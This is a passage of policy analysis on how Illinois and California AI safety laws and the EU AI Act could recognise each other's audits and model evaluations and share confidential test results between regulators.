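The American laws contain limited recognition clauses. Section 17 of the Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a designated federal rule if that rule requires, among other things, independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the Illinois law requires. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks the Illinois law. The clause covers only federal rules, so compliance with the EU's Code would not count.

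SB 813 directs the California agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, for instance by accepting audits prepared under substantially similar requirements. It does not limit this to American requirements. An evaluator that had passed a strict European check might therefore be able to reuse the evidence when applying for designation in California, although the agency would still have to find that the evidence met its own criteria.

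The AI Office could use an Illinois audit report as evidence of whether a developer follows its safety framework. The report could not replace the external model evaluation that the Code requires, because the auditor checks the company's compliance and need not test the model.

Confidentiality is easier to solve. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, where necessary, if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate protection. Such an arrangement could let the AI Office see the unredacted version of a test that a foreign regulator had accepted, if that regulator's law permitted it.

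A regulator that accepts foreign tests also accepts any mistakes in them, so it should still repeat a few each year, starting with those that found no problems.
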